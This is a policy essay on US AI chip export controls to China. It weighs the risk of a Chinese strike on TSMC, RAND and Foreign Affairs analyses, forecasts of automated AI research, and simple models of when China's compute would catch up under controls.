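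Moving production to Arizona could also weaken deterrence. Thompson sees some truth in Donald Trump's complaint that Taiwan treats TSMC as leverage to ensure that the United States defends it. If American companies no longer needed Taiwan, Beijing might expect less American resistance to an invasion. A strike would then deny the Americans less compute, but an attack for other reasons might seem less risky to Beijing.

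### Whether chips have protected Taiwan

The idea that TSMC protects Taiwan from China is often called the "silicon shield". The dependence claim matters only if this shield has done much to deter China, and the evidence for that is thin. China did not invade in the nearly four decades between the end of its civil war in 1949 and TSMC's founding in 1987, so other restraints were enough then. It also has not invaded since Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 or since the wider controls began in 2022, but that may be too short a time to reveal a slightly weaker shield.

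Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute the long peace mainly to the prospect of American military intervention and to Beijing's hope that the Taiwanese might one day accept a political settlement. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, calls the silicon shield a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it could otherwise lose the chance of reunification.

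China also depends on TSMC more than Thompson's account suggests. By ChinaTalk's count, legally imported, smuggled and rented foreign chips make up about two thirds of the compute that Chinese developers use, and TSMC made almost all of them. TSMC also made many of the processors inside Huawei's Ascend chips. By 2025 the controls had made much of this dependence indirect or illegal without ending it. The November 2026 rule on rented compute and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping Hopper chips to China may reduce it further.

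An invasion would not give China working chip factories. TSMC needs equipment, materials and servicing from the United States and its allies, and *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues that China would lose these inputs if it invaded and could not resume production. The LessWrong essay suggests that China might gain some of TSMC's expertise, but that the company's engineers probably would not cooperate after a war. China could still attack the factories to deny chips to the United States, but it has little prospect of gaining a chip industry by invading.

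China could also use the factories to bargain. It might blockade Taiwan or seize a few outlying islands, then demand looser export controls in return for ending the crisis. The LessWrong essay raises this possibility and suggests that an American government that did not value AI highly might agree. In that case, the controls would be one of Beijing's motives, and a blockade would do China less harm than a full war.

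The decision to sell H200 chips to China, which Thompson welcomed, partly tested both his remedy and Nvidia's claim about dependence. Beijing refused most of the chips, which counts against both. Nobody has tried the other half of Thompson's proposal, letting Huawei make its chips at TSMC. Beijing might find that more attractive because the designs would be Chinese, but the United States could still cut off the supply.

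Selling chips would probably reduce the risk of a strike in a different way, by lowering p. If Chinese laboratories had enough compute to keep up, Beijing would not fear a lockout. But the sales would also give up the lead that the controls are meant to create, so under Thompson's plan the United States would not get both the lead and the added safety.

### China's other motives and its readiness

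Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than AI. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventual reunification, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political considerations to remain the main factor even if the AI contest adds new ones. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be able to invade by 2027, but the order is not a decision to invade. The party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

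These dates fall in the same years as the supporters' critical window, which will make it hard to tell what caused a conflict. If China blockaded Taiwan in 2028, some people would blame the chip controls, although Beijing might have acted for reasons unrelated to AI. The LessWrong essay argues that a war over Taiwan could well come before either government takes artificial general intelligence seriously. It cites Manifold, a play-money prediction market, which put the odds of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay calls the 22% perhaps a little high, and its author has bet against it.

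Supporters of the controls have another reason to worry about a war over Taiwan: even if the controls did nothing to cause it, it could stop the growth of a compute edge that comes from Taiwan. The figures above suggest that the edge would last for some time on installed chips, but the American lead would widen much more slowly than Anthropic's scenarios imply.

Beijing also has reasons to wait. As of August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed to China's weak economy and to its armed forces' corruption scandals and limited combat experience. An amphibious invasion would test all of these far more than a missile strike on a few factories, so poor military readiness is less of a deterrent to a strike than to an invasion. But a strike alone would leave Taiwan independent in practice, enrage the people China wants to govern and invite American retaliation.

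### What RAND's researchers think of the danger

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war over artificial general intelligence is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

The strike Thompson describes would be an attempt to prevent an American monopoly. The RAND analysis treats that kind of war as less likely than one started by the country in the lead. If controls gave the United States a large lead, some American officials might want to attack Chinese laboratories or chip factories before China caught up, and China might then retaliate against TSMC. Critics of the controls have said less about this route to war, although it follows more directly from an American lead than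 Thompson's does.

Other researchers doubt that a lockout would be as harmful as Thompson assumes. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence, because no country could test a disarming first strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off computer networks. A nuclear-armed China would therefore remain extremely hard to invade or coerce, even if it were far behind in AI. This would lower H in the inequality. If H were 50 instead of 100 and the harm to China from striking were still 42, the chance of a lockout would have to exceed 84% for even a completely effective strike to make sense.

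Fearon may be right about the weapons, but Beijing could disagree with him. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. He names chip foundries among the possible targets of a preventive attack, but doubts that China would necessarily want to launch one. Chinese leaders might prefer to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, obtain the results through espionage, and then put them to use faster than the Americans do. If that were their plan, a strike on TSMC would slow the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private American company.

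Beijing would also have trouble estimating p. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI will probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. This uncertainty makes a deliberate strike less likely but a mistaken one more likely. Two contributors to the volume that includes Mueller's chapter disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives would be the most dangerous time, and argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself causes the danger, because companies and governments cut corners on safety and security.

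RAND's practical advice is mostly to make an attack less effective. According to Clark, the later RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race and make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the race takes. Resilience raises q, the chance that a strike fails to prevent a lockout, so it discourages an attack without requiring the United States to give up any chips. Data centres are much easier to disperse than TSMC's factories and packaging plants.

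### The problem of being believed in Beijing

Among supporters of the controls, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come closest to engaging with this danger. He grants that leaders who expect very powerful AI are more likely to attack a rival to stop its development. He treats this as a dilemma about how much to tell policymakers and as a reason to protect data centres, but does not ask whether restricting China's chips adds to the pressure to attack.

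Supporters of the controls could answer Thompson, with some justification, that a strike would come too late to deny much, that Beijing would have to risk nuclear war for it, and that the chip trade never did much to protect Taiwan. But the RAND study that Clark describes finds the risk of preventive attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a durable benefit for whoever comes first. The strong version of the argument for the controls involves nearly the same expectations, so supporters who persuade Chinese leaders of it would raise both p and H in Beijing's calculation.

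Supporters of the controls cannot easily make their case to American officials without Chinese leaders hearing it too. China's commerce ministry has publicly responded to one of Amodei's essays. So far, Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that its leaders do not expect a lockout soon, which lowers the risk of conflict. Supporters have reason to doubt that this will last, because they think the evidence for imminent automated research is strong enough to shape American policy. If they are right about the evidence, Chinese leaders may come to the same view.

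The timing of such a change would matter a lot. If Beijing became convinced only once automated research was under way and moving fast, a strike would deny the United States little. If it became convinced two or three years earlier, a strike would deny the United States far more, and China would have longer to catch up. Public warnings that the contest will be decided by a certain year, and controls that officials justify in those terms, make Beijing more likely to be convinced early.

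As with sabotage, the weak version of the argument creates less of this pressure, because falling behind would harm China only temporarily if it could expect to catch up later.

A government alarmed about a lockout would have less drastic options than war, including sabotage and a rush to buy, rent or smuggle every chip it could. Controls block some of those options, which makes a strike look better by comparison. They also give outsiders an early sign to watch for, because if Beijing suddenly let its companies import all the H200s they wanted, that would suggest its leaders had started to believe in the critical window.

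## How dates and speed decide the verdict

Two analysts who agree about Huawei's output, the scale of smuggling and the danger of war can still disagree about export controls because one expects automated AI research in 2028 and the other in 2040, or because one expects a much faster takeoff.

### Eight worlds and their advice on chips

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) tried to make such assumptions explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January). Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the Biden administration introduced the chip controls, and Feldman used to build AI systems for the government. They describe eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or hit limits for an extended period and stay uneven? Can rivals copy breakthroughs easily?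 Is China racing for the frontier, or spreading existing AI through its economy and waiting to imitate American advances?

| World | Where AI leads | Copying | Is China racing? | Advice on chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect compute, model parameters and key staff; nothing specific on export controls |
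| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Controls buy time if China copies models, but are nearly useless if it has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Nothing specific on export controls; use a brief lead to build defences or block others |
| 5 | Limited, uneven AI | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | Limited, uneven AI | Hard | No | Nothing specific on export controls; keep critical parts of the industry at home |
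| 7 | Limited, uneven AI | Easy | Yes | Controls bring less benefit and could even hurt the spread of American AI |
| 8 | Limited, uneven AI | Easy | No | Nothing specific on export controls; make American systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls by name only in the worlds where China races. The evidence from 2026 points instead to World 4 or World 8, where the article offers the least guidance on chips. Chinese models trail by months, so copying looks fairly easy, and Beijing turned away H200 chips that a racing government would have wanted. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Since a large order of chips takes 6 to 12 months to obtain and install, controls could matter even before China starts racing.

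The matrix has no dates, so superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 fall in the same world, although Chinese chipmakers would be in very different positions in those two years. Which world we are in also depends partly on policy, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, because tighter controls can make copying harder.

They advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, above all World 1. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse if its forecast changes.

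### Whether AI progress had stalled

Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied a month later in *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). It accepted that a blockade of the best chips might have made sense if superintelligence had been a few years away and only those chips could produce it, which it thinks is roughly what the Biden administration believed. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, traces the 2022 controls to the National Security Council's view that advanced chips would drive AI progress. He says the council held this view because models had improved predictably as developers added data, parameters and computing time.

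Brookings argued that this method had "hit a wall" by February 2026. New models brought modest gains on selected tests, customers could hardly tell the leading models apart, and future progress would come from useful applications such as coding tools. Zhipu had built a model with similar coding ability entirely on Chinese chips. On this view, strict controls would make American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals, without protecting any decisive advantage.

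The claim about a wall soon looked wrong. A week later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for the year already seemed much too conservative. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which rates models by the length of software task they complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The best model in January could handle tasks of about five hours, and she had expected that to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after its predecessor, though the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April.

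The most direct test came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking at unreleased models, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

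The exact figure is open to doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's cooperation.

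Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. Internal company data suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that start from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. AI can still speed up research without finishing long tasks alone, and Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute.

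Progress therefore did not stall in 2026, but nobody has shown that superintelligence is close. Brookings started from a mistaken premise but is still right that the case for strict chip controls is much weaker if automated research is a long way off.

### Two paths for China's compute

A simple model shows how far off it would have to be. Suppose that without controls China would have 40% as much compute as the United States and keep that share. With controls it has 10% at the start of 2027, but the controls also give its chip industry more customers and more urgency, so its share grows by 35% a year. The paths cross after t years, where

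10 × 1.35^t = 40

This gives t = ln 4 / ln 1.35, or about 4.6 years, which falls in the second half of 2031.

The last column of the table uses the earlier toy model of automated research, in which speed varies with the square root of compute. Without controls, American research would run 1.6 times as fast as Chinese research every year.

| Start of | China's compute with controls (% of US) | How much slower Chinese research runs |
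| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 2028 | 14% | 2.7 times |
| 2029 | 18% | 2.3 times |
| 2030 | 25% | 2.0 times |
| 2031 | 33% | 1.7 times |
| 2032 | 45% | 1.5 times |
| 2033 | 61% | 1.3 times |

The controls leave China with less compute throughout the critical window if it closes before the crossing, and with more if it opens after the crossing. If the window runs from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, China's share averages about 40% with or without controls.

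| Change to the model | Years until the paths cross |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 4.6 |
| China's share grows 20% a year | 7.6 |
| China's share grows 50% a year | 3.4 |
| Controls hold China to 5% at the start | 6.9 |
| Controls hold China to only 15% at the start | 3.3 |
| China would have 25% without controls | 3.1 |
| China would have 60% without controls | 6.0 |

The starting share of 10% is close to the earlier estimate that the world outside China has about 11 times as much compute as China. The 40% is a guess about a hypothetical world, but the ratio it implies, 2.5 to 1, is within IFP's range for new compute if the United States sold H200s without limit.

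The growth rate is the weakest input. On Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia and Huawei, China's share would fall to about 3% by the end of 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster. If the share then grew by 35% a year, the paths would not cross until 2037. They might never cross, because the crossing assumes that controls eventually give China more compute than free access to American chips would have. If Anthropic is right that China would have built the same industry anyway, China's share with controls could approach 40% without passing it.

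Enforcement changes the crossing date less than these assumptions do. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Removing a quarter of the starting share would delay the crossing by just under a year, and removing a third by about 16 months.

### How likely an early window has to be

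Nobody knows when the window will open, so a government has to weigh the possibilities. Let p be the chance that the window closes before the crossing. Suppose the controls bring a benefit of 10 if it does and a loss of 6 if it does not, because the United States then faces a stronger Chinese industry. Suppose too that they carry a cost of 1 either way, for the added risk of racing, retaliation and war. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions matter. Controls are worthwhile if

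10p − 6(1 − p) − 1 > 0

or p > 7/16, about 0.44.

| Change to the inputs | Controls pay if p exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.44 |
| Benefit of 20 | 0.27 |
| Benefit of 5 | 0.64 |
| Later loss of 12 | 0.59 |
| Later loss of 3 | 0.31 |
| Conflict cost of 3 | 0.56 |
| No conflict cost | 0.38 |
| Later loss of 6 even if the window closes early | 0.70 |

The last row describes a competition with no finish line, which is how Anthropic says it sees this one. This row probably fits supporters whose only argument for the controls is breathing room. For their argument to hold, that breathing room would have to be very valuable or very likely.

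Supporters often argue for controls by assuming a larger benefit, but a larger benefit also gives Beijing more reason for sabotage or a strike on TSMC. At a benefit of 40, controls would be worthwhile at odds of only 15% if the harm from conflict stayed at 1. If that harm grew in proportion to the benefit, to 4, the threshold would still be only 22%. If it quadrupled each time the benefit doubled, it would reach 16, and the threshold would be 48%, slightly higher than the original. Nobody knows how the harm from conflict grows with the benefit, so claims of an enormous benefit do not by themselves show that controls are worthwhile.

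### Early and late starts, fast and slow takeoffs

Suppose automated research begins in 2028 and the decisive progress is over within two years. In the model, China would have between 14% and 25% of American compute, and its research would run at most half as fast as America's. This is Amodei's case, and it is the most favorable one for the controls. Most of their drawbacks come after the period that matters, provided the lead lasts. American laboratories would also have installed most of their chips by then, which reduces what China could gain by attacking TSMC.

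With the same start and a takeoff that lasts until the mid-2030s, the crossing falls in the middle of the window. China starts far behind but closes some of the gap every year, and the early lead still matters in 2034 only if software progress feeds on itself strongly enough to preserve it. If the takeoff is this slow because better software keeps needing more hardware, compute matters more throughout, so both the early benefit and the later loss grow. The Asia Society's commercial argument also applies, because American companies would have several years to win customers before Chinese chips caught up.

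If automated research begins in 2036 and takes off within a year, chip controls adopted in the 2020s look like a mistake. The model should not be taken literally that far ahead, since it puts China level with the United States in 2034. But if China had a mature chip industry of its own by then, it would enter the takeoff year with compute that the United States could no longer withhold. A late start and a slow takeoff would be the worst combination for the controls, since the United States would have lost sales, goodwill and its allies' patience for little benefit. Jeffrey Ding expects something close to this, with AI spreading through economies and armies over decades.

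Automated research might also begin soon, in the first half of 2027. The chips that would decide such a contest are already in data centres or on order, so new controls would have little effect. Looser rules would also have little effect, except on the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips equal about a sixth of China's compute at the end of 2026, and companies could install them within months if Beijing let them in. The controls adopted since 2022 would still matter because they have already shaped how much compute each side has.

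### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes the most detailed forecasts of automated research. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding systems had improved faster than expected. In August, the group reported only slightly earlier dates and a somewhat slower takeoff, after accounting for the time developers need to train new models before they can use better methods. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, largely because of METR's report.

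Two other sources use broader groups of forecasters. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions. Each of the two dates below, taken from its list of AGI questions in July 2026, combines predictions from roughly 1,800 to 1,900 people.

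| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | The same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) |
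| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes several tests, including a conversation test, exam mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
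| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: a harder set of tests that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI: better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |

Differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the spread in forecasts. An AI system could take over coding or AI research long before it could do every office job. But the AI Futures Project's definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and the project's forecasters still give such an AI up to a 65% chance of arriving two decades before the median date given by the institute's experts. Those experts answered in April and May, before METR's November report. In another 2026 publication,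 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The November forecast has weaknesses too. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, largely because of one report whose best evidence is secret. Simple extrapolations in the post give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the shift is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones reports that even the people most worried about AI takeover mostly place the extreme risks a few years away.

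An early start is not enough to put p above the break-even point of 0.44, because the takeoff must also be fast. Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. As a rough guide, multiplying that by a 75% chance of a start before 2030 gives 45%, almost exactly the break-even point. Halstead's 60% for automated coding by January 2030 would give 36%, and a 90% chance of an early start would give 54%. The median expert in the June survey would probably be far below the break-even point. The 60% chance of acceleration may also be too high to use here, since progress could accelerate and still not settle anything by 2031.

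Halstead thinks a takeoff of more than five years would become quite unlikely once AI also sped up chip design and manufacturing. He gives a 25% chance that some step that AI cannot speed up would make the takeoff last at least six months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down. A pause would move the critical window closer to the crossing. In the model, delaying automated research from the start of 2028 to the start of 2030 would raise China's compute from 14% to 25% of America's. Under Epoch AI's chip forecasts, that percentage falls until the end of 2028, so a short pause would not reduce the American lead in compute, but it would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up in software.

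### Whether the date keeps receding

Ding thinks policymakers should not trust short timelines at all. In ChinAI, he points out that Amodei's January 2025 essay put transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's May 2026 paper concerns 2028. He says he has been hearing that AGI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. He argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the long-run drawbacks of the controls matter more and their benefits matter less.

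Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is probably right about at least one date. It turned Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 into a testable claim and argued that it would probably fail. In late 2026, METR found that Anthropic's researchers still directed the work themselves, although it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

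Recent forecasts have moved earlier, whereas a date that always stayed two years away would get later by one year every year. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 in April, and by November he expected a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Cotra also found that she had been too cautious. A commenter on Ding's article made the related complaint that it hardly considers the possibility of AI improving itself.

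The forecasts have moved both later and earlier, though. The AI Futures Project's scenario put the intelligence explosion in 2027. Its forecasters later postponed their dates by years, but they wrote in the title of their November post that it would happen in 2027 "after all". Ding would have a better argument if he pointed out that Washington cannot easily design a policy around a window that experts move by three years in a few months.

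In the model, automated research could slip from 2027 to 2029 without changing the verdict, as long as the takeoff was fast, but a slip past 2031 would reverse it. If supporters were still saying in the second half of 2029 that automated research was two years away, the window would open at about the time of the crossing, and chip controls would no longer provide an advantage. Supporters could answer Ding more convincingly if they named such a date in advance. Lifting the controls in 2029 would not undo the harm they had done, however, because Huawei would keep the factories and customers it had gained by then.

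### Selling chips now and denying them later

Supporters of export controls need the compute edge only during the critical window, so Washington could in principle sell chips to China until the window approached and then stop. Until then, Chinese companies would keep using Nvidia's software, Huawei would have fewer customers, and Beijing would have less reason to fear a lockout.

Buyers keep their chips when sales stop, so China's share would fall only as compute elsewhere grew. By the earlier estimates, compute outside China a little more than doubles each year. If China reached 40% of American compute and sales then stopped, its share would fall to about 19% after one year and 9% after two, not counting the chips it makes itself. Washington would have to stop sales about two years before the window opened to get back to the 10% assumed in the model under continuous controls. If it stopped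 only when automated research began, China's share would average about 28% over the following year.

A government would therefore have to predict the start of automated research two years ahead, which forecasters have not managed to do. It would also have to hide its intentions, because Chinese companies that expected a cut-off would stockpile chips, as they did with high-bandwidth memory. And officials who had spent years defending the sales would have to end them based on a forecast, against the wishes of Nvidia and the Treasury, which takes a quarter of the proceeds.

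Something like this happened by accident on a small scale in 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in one quarter would be 80,000 chips, about 2% of China's compute. Then Nvidia stopped shipping. Mainly because Beijing restricted imports, the sales were too small and brief to make Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia, so they are a weak test of the idea.

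If the aim is to supply computing power now and cut it off later, renting chips to Chinese customers works better than selling them, because rented chips stay outside China. The remote-access rule of November 2026 shows how a later denial might work. The rule is only a partial cut-off, but the threat of losing future chip supplies could make many data-centre operators drop Chinese customers. American policy at the end of 2026 does the opposite, restricting rentals that Washington could later withdraw while still allowing licensed sales of H200s that it could not take back.

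Tool controls fare differently because a lithography machine keeps making chips for many years, and a later ban can't take away what engineers learned by running it, as SMIC has shown. Selling tools now and denying them later would therefore achieve very little.

Tool controls do little to China's starting share in the model, but they slow its growth. If they cut that growth from 35% to 20% a year, the crossing would move from 2031 to 2034. That delay would help most if automated research comes late, which is when chip controls help least.

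A government that put the chance of an early window well below 44% could therefore sell chips and keep the tool controls. Thompson recommends much the same combination, but his reason is Taiwan. The combination would be a poor choice if automated research began in 2028, because the chips sold in 2027 would still be running. Tool controls could also cause their own crossing, though later, if they pushed Chinese companies to develop EUV machines instead of buying them from ASML.

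Sullivan and Feldman advise preferring reversible policies, but that advice is hard to apply to any of these choices. A president can restore chip sales with a new rule, as Trump did in January 2026, but cannot make Chinese companies stop buying from Huawei. Chips already sold lose most of their importance within two or three years, as newer ones outnumber them. Selling a chipmaking tool is the hardest of the three to undo, because the machine and the experience of running it could still be adding to China's compute in the late 2030s.
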